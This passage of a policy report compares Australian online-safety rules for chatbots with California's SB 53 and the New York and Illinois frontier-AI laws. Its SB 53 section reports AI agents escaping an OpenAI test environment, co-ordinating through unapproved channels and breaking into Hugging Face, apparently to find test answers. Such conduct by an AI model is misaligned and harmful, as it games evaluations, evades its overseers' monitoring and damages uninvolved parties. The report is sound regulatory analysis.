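Even the later changes may have had other causes. eSafety had registered enforceable rules on age checks five weeks before it sent the notices, and those rules took effect on 9 March 2026. Every company therefore had a legal deadline, whether or not it received a notice. Character.AI also faced wrongful death lawsuits over its interactions with young users, according to iTnews. The best evidence that the notices had an effect is probably Nomi's work on detecting child abuse material, because the new rules dealt with other kinds of content. But Nomi already had obligations under the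 older standards, so the notice may only have reminded it of them.

### The enforceable codes of March 2026

The age-restricted material codes introduced penalties for some failures that had carried none under the expectations. Industry associations drafted the codes after eSafety demanded stronger protection for children in July 2024, according to eSafety's *New industry codes seek to take on AI chatbots*. The codes became legally enforceable when eSafety registered them. It registered one of the main codes on 9 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Relevant Electronic Services Online Safety Code*.

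That code covers messaging, dating and gaming services, including any companion chatbots they contain. *Schedule 5* (eSafety, 2025), the text of the code, requires a company to assess the risk that its companion will generate each of five kinds of material: pornography, other highly explicit sexual material, self-harm material, severe violence, and instructions for violence. The company's duties then depend on the level of risk.

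- **High risk:** The company must check ages and keep children from the chatbot or the material, where this is technically feasible and reasonably practicable. It must also test whether the checks work.
- **Moderate risk:** The company can check ages or, instead, prevent the chatbot from generating the material, test its models regularly and correct weaknesses.
- **Low risk:** None of the code's eight measures for companion chatbots applies.

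If a chatbot exists mainly to generate one of the five kinds of material, the company must treat that risk as high. Otherwise the company rates its own risk, which gives it a reason to choose a low rating. To limit this, the code requires a written method, competent assessors and recorded reasons. This is management-based regulation of the kind Coglianese and Lazer described, but eSafety can pursue penalties against a company either for failing to assess its risks or for failing to control them.

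The code also requires some reporting. For high and moderate risks, a company must publicly explain how it protects children and tell eSafety about changes that significantly affect the risk. It does not have to disclose confidential information, which makes these updates weaker than a transparency notice.

Several of the problems the notices uncovered fall outside the eight measures. The measures set no minimum number of moderators. Inman Grant said the codes required companion chatbots to provide crisis and mental health information, but none of the eight measures requires this, so the requirement presumably comes from elsewhere in the codes. The five kinds of material also leave out emotional dependence, one of her main concerns about companions. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* reports that the lower house of Parliament later amended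 the Digital Duty of Care bill to cover chatbots that encourage such dependence.

A week before the codes took effect, Reuters found that the companies behind 30 of the 50 products it reviewed had taken no apparent steps to comply. Nine products had age checks in place or announced, and the other 11 either had filters for all users or belonged to companies that planned to leave Australia. Three-quarters of the companion chatbots had no filters or age checks, either working or planned. Nomi told Reuters that it would comply but gave no details.

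### Enforcement since March 2026

When a company breaks a code, eSafety can first issue a *direction to comply*, and an immediate fine is unusual. If the company ignores the direction, a court can impose a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The maximum had risen to A$54.6 million by late November 2026, according to HeadTopics' *eSafety Assesses Candy AI Porn Site Over Age Verification Compliance*.

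eSafety (2026) took its first action for systemic breaches of the new codes in May, against a "nudify" service, which makes fake sexual images of real people. The Argentine company had ignored earlier contact and was drawing nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. eSafety gave it 14 days to improve. eSafety's *Direction to comply* (2026) cites missing age checks under a separate code for websites and similar services. If a foreign company ignores both the direction and the threat of a fine, eSafety can order search engines to stop listing its site. For a small company with no Australian office, this may be the more credible threat.

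eSafety took action over the same two clauses against another unnamed service in June. On 6 November it found that a third unnamed company had failed to carry out risk assessments or to explain its risk rating on request. eSafety's *Enforcement actions and outcomes* cites the clause on companion chatbots in that case, so the rules for companions had produced at least one finding of a breach within eight months.

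As of 20 November 2026, eSafety's list of actions named none of the four companies that had received notices. One of them could be a company whose name was withheld in the cases under the new codes. But since the notices, the only actions listed under the older standards on unlawful material concerned Telegram and Roblox. eSafety had therefore listed no action against Chai or Nomi over their apparent failure to report child abuse material, eight months after publishing their answers.

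At the end of November, eSafety was also assessing Candy AI, a large provider of pornographic chatbots whose chief executive lives in Sydney. eSafety had not yet reached a finding. The company said that it checked users' ages before showing adult material, and that eSafety had not contacted it.

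## Australia's Digital Duty of Care law of 2026

Australia decided to replace its expectations and the narrower codes and standards after an independent statutory review of the Online Safety Act. The review delivered 67 recommendations in October 2024, including a single, overarching duty of care for online services.

The Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety* summarises the review's reasons. According to the review, ad hoc amendments to the Act would keep falling behind, and market forces alone would not make online services put safety first, because the services earn money by holding people's attention, sometimes through addictive design or extreme content. This is the hard case in Coglianese and Lazer's model, where a safeguard loses the company money.

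Michelle Rowland, then communications minister, adopted the idea in November 2024. She wanted to move from reacting to harmful content towards "systems-based prevention", according to CathNews NZ's *Australia will impose a 'digital duty of care' on tech companies* (2024). She also thought existing fines, then under A$1 million, were out of step with other consumer protection penalties, according to FBC News' *Social media duty of care to users 'a game changer'*.

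Parliament passed the law on 25 November 2026. The governing Labor Party lacked a Senate majority and needed the support of the Greens, a smaller party that wanted a tougher law. The vote was 36 to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the lower house, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*. The law takes effect a year after passage, according to Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026), so the expectations, codes and standards should remain in force until late 2027.

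### The duty and its list of harms

The September draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), is the fullest public account of how the duty works. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the Act's wording may differ from the details below.

Under the draft, anyone responsible for an online service must ensure a safe online environment "so far as is reasonably practicable". What is practicable depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the company knows or ought to know about it, and what safeguards exist. The company can also consider a safeguard's cost, including whether that cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

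A safe environment has three parts:

- **For everyone:** protection from "seriously harmful" material and conduct. The list includes child sexual abuse, grooming, threats of violence, support for terrorism, encouragement of suicide or self-harm, and instructions for committing a crime.
- **For children:** protection from further material, such as pornography and encouragement of disordered eating, and from harmful design features.
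- **For under-16s on social media:** no endless feeds, personalised recommendations, disappearing posts or similar features.

The draft expressly covers services that let users generate material with AI and share it through another online service. Mondaq gives chatbots and image generators as examples and notes that existing categories already covered some of them. The duty applies to the company that provides a service and to anyone who controls it day to day. OpenAI would therefore owe the duty for ChatGPT. It is less clear that a developer would owe it for a companion chatbot that another company runs on the developer's model.

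### Risk assessments: submitted or produced on request?

Each provider must write an assessment of all reasonably foreseeable risks from its service, at least once a year and before any change that could create new risks. The assessment must identify the content and design features behind each risk, estimate its likelihood and severity, and explain how well the company expects its safeguards to work and why. This explanation would have been useful in the companion chatbot inquiry, where companies often did not know their tools' error rates. eSafety can also prescribe the benchmarks companies use.

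Press accounts differ on whether companies must submit their assessments routinely or only on request. Goel (2026), in *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, reports that companies must submit assessments to regulators at least once a year and notify them before making significant changes. The draft required neither, but a company had to keep each assessment for six years and hand it over within 30 days of a request. Mondaq's *Digital Duty Of Care Proposed For Online Services* (2026) describes the draft the same way.

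The reading that risk assessments must be produced on request is better supported, because it rests on statutory text. But Parliament changed the rules on risk assessments after September, for example by adding addictive features to what they must cover, and a late amendment could have introduced annual submission. Alternatively, Goel may have mistaken a duty to assess every year for a duty to submit every year.

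If companies must submit risk assessments only on request, eSafety will see the assessments of companies it already suspects, much as it did with notices. The draft lets eSafety avoid this by ordering a whole class of services to publish specified information, including their risk assessments. These otherwise private assessments would then be public on an ongoing basis.

### What the reporting powers now serve

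The draft keeps transparency notices in much the same form but lets eSafety ask directly how far a company is complying with the Act and how effective its measures are. The kind of answer that previously led to a critical press release could now be used as evidence in a penalty case.

| Question | Expectations, from 2022 | Digital Duty of Care |
|---|---|---|
| What are the duties? | Safety expectations | An enforceable duty, which includes assessing risks and acting on the assessment |
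| What triggers a report? | A transparency notice or an information request | A notice, a request for a risk assessment, or an order that a class of services publish information |
| Who receives it? | eSafety, which published summaries | eSafety, which may publish reports or summaries; the public, where eSafety orders publication |
| Who checks it? | eSafety's staff, mostly from written answers | eSafety's staff, with powers to obtain documents and test services; approved university researchers |
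| What is penalised? | Failure to answer | Failure to answer, a missing risk assessment, or weak safeguards |

Letting eSafety check compliance itself may matter as much as the new penalties. eSafety could demand documents relevant to a possible breach and question witnesses under oath. It could also open accounts under false identities to test a service, and generate material with AI to see what the service produces. These powers partly address Inman Grant's complaint about relying on what companies report about themselves. In the companion chatbot inquiry, eSafety could have checked for itself whether Chai referred a suicidal user to support.

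Two smaller provisions address problems that X Corp. and Telegram exposed. eSafety could require a foreign company to name a contact person living in Australia, and anything eSafety served on that person would count as served on the company. Extending the duty to whoever controls a service day to day would also make it harder to argue that eSafety had pursued the wrong corporate entity.

### Penalties and private lawsuits

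The maximum penalty for breaching the duty is A$109.2 million or 5% of global turnover, whichever is greater. The percentage is higher once turnover passes about A$2.2 billion. Skipping the risk assessment, or failing to take effective measures in response to it, counts as a breach of the duty, so *P₁* and *P₂* in Coglianese and Lazer's model are now both positive.

The draft also raised the maximum penalty for ignoring a transparency notice from 500 penalty units to 6,000. At the unit value in November 2026, that is about A$10.9 million for a company, up from A$910,000. A company still has a reason to pay this penalty rather than supply evidence against itself, because the penalty for unsafe conduct remains at least ten times as large. For a company with a turnover of A$100 billion, it would be over 450 times as large, unless Parliament also tied the reporting penalty to turnover. The new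 powers to obtain documents make withholding answers less effective, since eSafety no longer has to depend on the company's written answers. Individuals who ignore demands for documents could face up to 12 months in prison.

Large penalties would still require a court case, and the case against X Corp. took more than two years. Without going to court, eSafety could only issue a company an infringement notice of 600 penalty units (about A$218,000) for each alleged breach under the draft.

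Private lawsuits give companies another reason to comply. The Greens secured a right for Australians to sue a service for damages, individually or as a group, if it breaches its duty. Previously, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026), people could take such complaints only to eSafety, which lacked resources and enforcement powers. Goel mentions negligence and consumer law as other routes, though complex ones. Private claims could reach companies that eSafety has no time to pursue, but the victim must be able to identify the harm and prove what caused it.

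### Objections and concessions

DIGI, a lobby group whose members include Meta and TikTok, said the law was too vague for businesses to know how to comply. This complaint is stronger than it would have been against the expectations, which carried no fines. The new law also replaces the codes, which let providers of companion chatbots choose from specific measures for each level of risk. eSafety may publish guidelines, but the draft did not oblige it to. However, the codes' precision left gaps, such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A general duty can cover an unlisted danger as long as it involves a listed harm.

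DIGI also said the process had been rushed, according to Biometric Update's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care with fines tied to global revenue* (2026). This is a fair objection about the text of the draft, since companies had only two weeks, from 8 to 22 September, to comment on it. The objection is weaker about the policy itself, because companies had known about the plan for almost two years and the government had consulted them before it published *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026) in May.

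Google told a Senate inquiry that the rules on age checks might force it to block under-18s from email, messaging and file storage, because people can use those services to send pornography. It wanted the rules to apply only to services that exist mainly to distribute pornography. According to Information Age's *Google says Aussies face more age checks under 'duty of care'*, Google also complained that the bill before Parliament had dropped privacy from the September draft's list of factors that a company could weigh. The government said the final amendments would strengthen privacy protections.

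The opposition Coalition objected mainly on free speech grounds. The Liberal Party's *Coalition opposes Labor's digital duty of care bill it's current form* (2026) argued that the draft gave too much power to the communications minister, who could have added new harms to the list without a vote in Parliament. The government gave up that power and wrote a longer fixed list instead, according to Head Topics' *Australians to gain right to sue social media companies*, a digest of other outlets' reports. The government also narrowed the phrase "hostile attitudes" towards women, which Goel says now refers to material such as depictions of hatred or the promotion of violence.

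These changes did not satisfy the opposition. Its leader, Angus Taylor, called the bill "a blank check for political censorship" and promised to repeal it if he wins the 2028 election. The minister can still decide which services count as social media and which design features are harmful, and the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey told the Senate inquiry that Parliament should not have left either decision to the minister. Even with a clearer list, a company has reason to remove too much, because it risks a huge penalty for leaving up harmful material and, as far as the draft shows, none for removing lawful material.

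Some supporters thought the law did too little. The Greens wanted penalties of 10% of global revenue and an end to infinite scrolling, but got 5% and a right for users to opt out of addictive features. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked for certified risk assessors and a senior officer in Australia accountable for the quality of each assessment. Its policy adviser worried that assessments would otherwise become "just a box-ticking exercise", and the early record of the US food safety rules suggests that this concern was justified.

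The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee, which heard this evidence, reported on 20 November and split along party lines. The committee said in its report, *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), that the government would add the right to sue. It also discussed calls to strengthen the risk assessments, concerns about their burden, and which public health, public interest and religious material the duty should exclude. The Coalition's communications spokeswoman, Sarah Henderson, dissented and recommended abandoning the bill. Parliament passed the bill on 25 November.

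### Would the duty reach help with a biological weapon?

The list of harms has no entry for weapons of mass destruction, but the draft has a broad entry for instructions to commit a crime. Making a biological weapon is a crime in Australia, so step-by-step instructions from a chatbot would probably be covered. The victims would not have to be users of the chatbot, because the draft recognised harm from material whether or not a user experiences it.

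Under the draft, what is reasonably practicable depends on the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood, so even a small chance of mass deaths could justify expensive safeguards. The draft would also presumably require a company to assess the new risks before replacing its chatbot's model with a more capable one, which resembles what a safety framework requires before a release.

The duty covers troubleshooting advice less clearly than it covers an obvious recipe. Someone making a virus may mostly need to know why an experiment failed, but the same advice is lawful and useful to a hospital laboratory, so a court might not regard it as instruction for a crime. The draft also defined safety as protecting people in Australia from harmful material. The law therefore might not apply when a chatbot gives the same help to a user overseas, even if the resulting virus reached Australia.

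The law is less able to address dangers that arise before or outside a public service. A thief might steal a model, or an AI system might break out of a test environment and attack other computers, without any Australian using an online service. The draft did not require incident reports that would alert a regulator to such events. Testing would also be difficult, because eSafety could generate material only if producing it was not an offence, which may rule out realistic tests for weapons instructions.

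The risk assessments might cover some of this. The law firm Mallesons (2026), in *Digital duty of care*, points out that they must address all reasonably foreseeable risks, not just those within the duty, so a developer might have to record a catastrophic risk that the duty does not oblige it to prevent. eSafety probably could not then penalise weak safeguards. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) saw little sign that the draft's wider wording would extend in practice to risks such as election interference, because the draft defined a safe environment in terms of harmful content and conduct. The same argument applies to a stolen model.

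Such gaps will take longer to close because of the concession on free speech. Under the September draft, the minister could have added a missing harm by legal instrument, but now Parliament must amend the Act. The government was preparing separate AI legislation, which Mondaq's *Digital Regulation In Australia* (2026) forecast for early 2027.

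## California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) targets catastrophic risk, where Australia's duty of care leaves gaps because it was built around harmful content. SB 53 applies only to frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It sets almost no safety standards itself but requires each of the largest developers to write and publish its own safety framework. The state can seek a penalty if a developer doesn't follow its framework.

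### From SB 1047 to the California Report

Before SB 53, California considered a stricter bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* of 2024. It would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm, hire an outside auditor every year, and be able to shut a model down completely. The Legislature passed the bill, but Governor Newsom vetoed it, as the law firm Goodwin (2025) recounts.

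In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller models could be just as dangerous, so the bill might give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that its rules did not depend on whether anyone was using a model for something risky. He asked a group of experts to advise on an alternative, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025.

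Bommasani and colleagues supported transparency partly because tobacco and oil companies had evidence that their products caused harm long before the public saw it. A government that waits for AI companies to volunteer their findings could likewise see evidence of harm long after the companies do. Their report recommended disclosure, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation of companies' safety claims. It took no position on any particular bill.

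SB 53 adopted key elements of the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It adopted outside evaluation in a weaker form, because a large developer must disclose how it uses outside evaluators but doesn't have to use any. It weakened SB 1047's duty of care even more. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the duty appears only in the unenforceable opening findings, where legislators wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care".

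Newsom's objection about size still applies to SB 53, which also selects models by the computing power used to train them. Legislators conceded in the findings that models from smaller companies might pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation. But a badly chosen threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company wrongly covered by it has to write some reports, whereas SB 1047 could have exposed the company to a lawsuit over how carefully it had built its model. Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework", in a signing statement quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

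### Which developers and which risks

SB 53 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations, including both the original training run and later adjustments to the model. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training at this scale, so it can owe duties before it has a finished model. It becomes a *large frontier developer* if it and its affiliates had revenue above US$500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers.

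Catastrophic risk means a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than US$1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of the following:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
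- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes risks from information already public in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

The single-incident requirement could exclude harm spread across many victims. If an unsupervised AI agent stole US$10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the total loss would be US$2 billion, but the thefts would meet the threshold only if a court treated them as one incident. The harms that eSafety investigated at companion chatbot companies would almost never qualify, because they usually affect one child at a time.

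### What developers must disclose

A large developer's safety framework must cover ten topics. The central ones are how the developer decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews that decision and those safeguards before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also explain how the developer responds to incidents, uses outside evaluators, and protects *model weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds and that a thief could copy. It must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. The other topics are internal governance, updates to the framework, and the use of national, international, and industry standards.

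The developer must describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law does not specify how dangerous a capability has to be before safeguards apply, or how strong the safeguards should be. According to an analysis for a California Assembly committee, the bill prescribed no particular standards. The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification.

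Every frontier developer must also publish a *transparency report* by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps it took under its framework. It can include all this in a *system card*, the technical report that many developers already publish with a model. Letting outsiders use a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as a release, so a model can be tested for months before a public report is required.

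The state receives some information about models that stay inside the company. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule they set. The office must limit access to staff who need the summaries, which are exempt from disclosure under the state's public records law.

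Developers can also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the full version for five years. The Act does not require them to send that version to anyone, and it does not empower any agency to send a company a list of questions, as eSafety can. An official who doubts a redaction must rely on another legal power, such as a subpoena.

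### What the state can penalise

Only the attorney general can seek a civil penalty under the Act, of up to US$1 million per violation depending on severity. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, even where smaller ones have the same duty.

| Requirement | Who must comply | Is there a civil penalty? |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework that covers the ten topics | Large developers | Yes |
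| Follow that framework | Large developers | Yes |
| Publish a report when releasing a model | All frontier developers; more detail from large ones | Large developers only |
| Send summaries of risks from internal use | Large developers | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents | All frontier developers | Large developers only |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | All frontier developers | Large developers only |
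| Adopt safeguards of a particular strength | Nobody | No |

Suppose two large developers, A and B, train equally dangerous models. Developer A promises in its framework that outside biologists will test every model before release, but it skips the test to meet a deadline. Developer B states in its framework that it relies on its own staff for testing. Only Developer A has broken the law, although no outsider tested either model.

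Under SB 53, the state can penalise a developer for having no plan or for failing to carry it out, so *P₁* and *P₂* in Coglianese and Lazer's model are both positive. But the developer writes the plan knowing that *P₂* will apply to it, which gives it a reason to promise little and use vague language. Publicity partly counters this, because a developer that weakens its framework has to publish the change and defend it. However, the 30-day period seems to let the developer release a model first and explain afterwards.

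The penalties are small for companies of this size. One violation could cost a company that barely qualifies as a large developer at most 0.2% of its annual revenue, while the maximum penalty under Australia's new duty of care is at least 5% of global turnover. The total under SB 53 could rise if a court found many violations, but the Act does not explain how to count them. A developer that omits a promised safeguard for 60 days might have committed one violation or 60.

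Employees may be the state's best source of information about whether a developer follows its framework. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, and certain managers and colleagues. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. Once the employee shows that the report contributed to the employer's action, the employer must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

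### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Legislature found that the largest developers had already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 made these frameworks binding on 1 January 2026. Within six weeks, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating its framework.

The accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in early February. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was OpenAI's first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework called for special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them.

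OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It also said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in tests. But OpenAI had no definitive way to measure this ability and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts.

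Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted the claim about autonomy, because an earlier and less capable OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

If Calvin's reading is right, OpenAI's good intentions would not be a complete defence, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but not failures to follow a framework. If OpenAI's reading is right, the case would depend on whether the model had long-range autonomy, which outsiders could not establish from a published summary.

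The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty over the release is publicly known. Disclosure worked roughly as its supporters hoped in this case. A small group compared two documents that OpenAI had to publish and raised a specific objection within days. But much also depends on the wording a developer chooses. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, complained about "how low the floor SB 53 sets is", since a company could adopt any plan it liked and change it as needed.

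### The Hugging Face break-in as a reporting question

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to find the answers to the test. About 700 agents took part, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company's systems from start to finish by themselves.

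SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a *critical safety incident* to the Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

| Event | How the July break-in compares |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and death or injury results | No known death or injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | An unsupervised cyberattack, but no known loss near 50 casualties or US$1 billion |
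| The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no known death or injury |
| A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the rule on deception could plausibly apply, because it doesn't require anyone to be hurt. It excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking, probably not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI, so the exclusion might not apply.

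It is harder to say whether the agents used "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer". Breaking through a technical barrier isn't necessarily deception. But OpenAI described agents that "collaborate through unapproved channels", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A court might regard this as hiding their activity from OpenAI's monitors.

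It is also arguable whether the attack meets the requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk. TheWrap's *Rob Bonta* reports that it did no serious damage. But hundreds of agents co-ordinated the attack without anyone ordering it, which is a plausible sign that a later one could do far more damage.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, took the narrower view at a legislative hearing on 10 August, saying that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* relays a similar account from Politico. The Institute for Law & AI considered it "far from clear" whether the incident triggered the reporting laws of California, New York or Illinois. Snow's view carries weight because his office receives the reports, but it would not bind a court.

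No report to the office is publicly known. OpenAI could have filed one voluntarily, and the state's public records law would not require the office to release it. The office's first annual summary of incidents is due from January 2027, but it will anonymize and combine the reports.

If the break-in counted under SB 53, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering it to report it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible, so the deadline would have been 5 August at the latest. OpenAI therefore told the public sooner than the law might have required it to tell the state. The attack lasted only about two and a half days, so even a report filed on time could have arrived long after it ended.

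Counting from discovery also gives more time to a developer that monitors its models badly. OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that the agents had escaped.

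When a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has a shorter deadline of 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Nothing public suggests that the July attack posed such a risk, but the rule could fail in a worse attack because the 24 hours begin only once the event counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose an escaped agent starts switching off equipment at a hospital and nobody has yet been hurt. The loss of control has not caused injury, so unless the agent also deceived its developer, the 24-hour deadline might not apply until a patient was harmed.

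SB 53's definition of a "critical safety incident" leaves out most near misses. Developers therefore don't have to report every odd test result, but the state may not learn of the failures that would best warn it of a disaster.

### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta told TheWrap in September 2026 that his office was looking "very closely" at OpenAI and Anthropic, another large AI developer. The office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena in October and sued the company on 16 November.

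The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could in principle use a breach of SB 53 to support its claim. But Bonta could sue without showing that the break-in was a critical safety incident.

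The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose penalty clause provides only for fines. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, in the lawsuit, Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state also seeks US$2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. The state would have to prove 400 violations against a defendant to match SB 53's maximum fine for a single violation, so the court orders are probably worth more to it than the fines.

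The investigation has already produced information that SB 53's incident reports apparently had not. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that agents it was testing had escaped its control on more than 80 occasions. That figure counts losses of control, not confirmed attacks on other companies, and many of the incidents may have been harmless. But SB 53 generally requires a report only after someone has been hurt, so the state would have learned little from it about how often developers lose control of their models.

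In a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI objected that it was being singled out for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. The complaint has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days of OpenAI's announcement, according to The Next Web. OpenAI also pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. No court had ruled on the allegations when Bonta filed the case.

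### Proposals to strengthen the law

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models under training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another company's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. That wording would cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face whether or not anyone was injured. It would also go beyond disclosure, because developers would have to monitor their models as well as describe how they do so. Engadget writes that OpenAI had opposed SB 53 in 2024, but the bill before the Legislature that year was SB 1047.

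The Legislature appears not to have amended SB 53 during its first year, but in September Newsom signed separate laws on auditors and other outside verifiers of AI systems. He also ordered a review of the state's AI safety laws and released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. They would replace much of SB 53's reliance on developers' own plans. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and independent bodies would test whether developers met them.

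CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several proposed changes to reporting. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, report more kinds of incidents, and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees, whom SB 53 does not cover.

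The most drastic proposal would let officials order a model shut down immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that humans would lose control. A developer could challenge the order in court, but the order would apply in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could act only if they learned of the danger in time, so the power would depend heavily on faster incident reports and a broader definition of an incident.

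The recommendations need the Legislature's approval. Lawmakers could introduce bills starting 7 December 2026, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026).

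## New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315

New York and Illinois copied the core of California's SB 53. Their laws use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and catastrophic risk, and they require the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework covering the same ten topics. Each state also added a check that SB 53 lacks. New York created an office to supervise developers, and Illinois requires an annual outside audit. Both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's audits start a year later, so neither law has an enforcement record yet.

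### What New York removed before its law took effect

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed to amend it. She objected in a memorandum that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text, so descriptions of the 2025 bill are a poor guide to the current law.

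Most importantly, the final Act dropped the 2025 bill's enforceable safety duty, which barred a large developer from releasing a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also cut the maximum penalties from US$10 million to US$1 million for a first violation and from US$30 million to US$3 million for later ones.

The amendments also narrowed the list of reportable incidents. According to the National Law Review, the earlier list included the theft or escape of model weights, unauthorised use of a model, and critical failures of technical or administrative controls. The final Act uses California's four events, three of which count only if someone is harmed. The break-in at Hugging Face might well have counted as a failure of technical controls under the earlier list, but under the final text it raises the same doubts about deception as it does in California.

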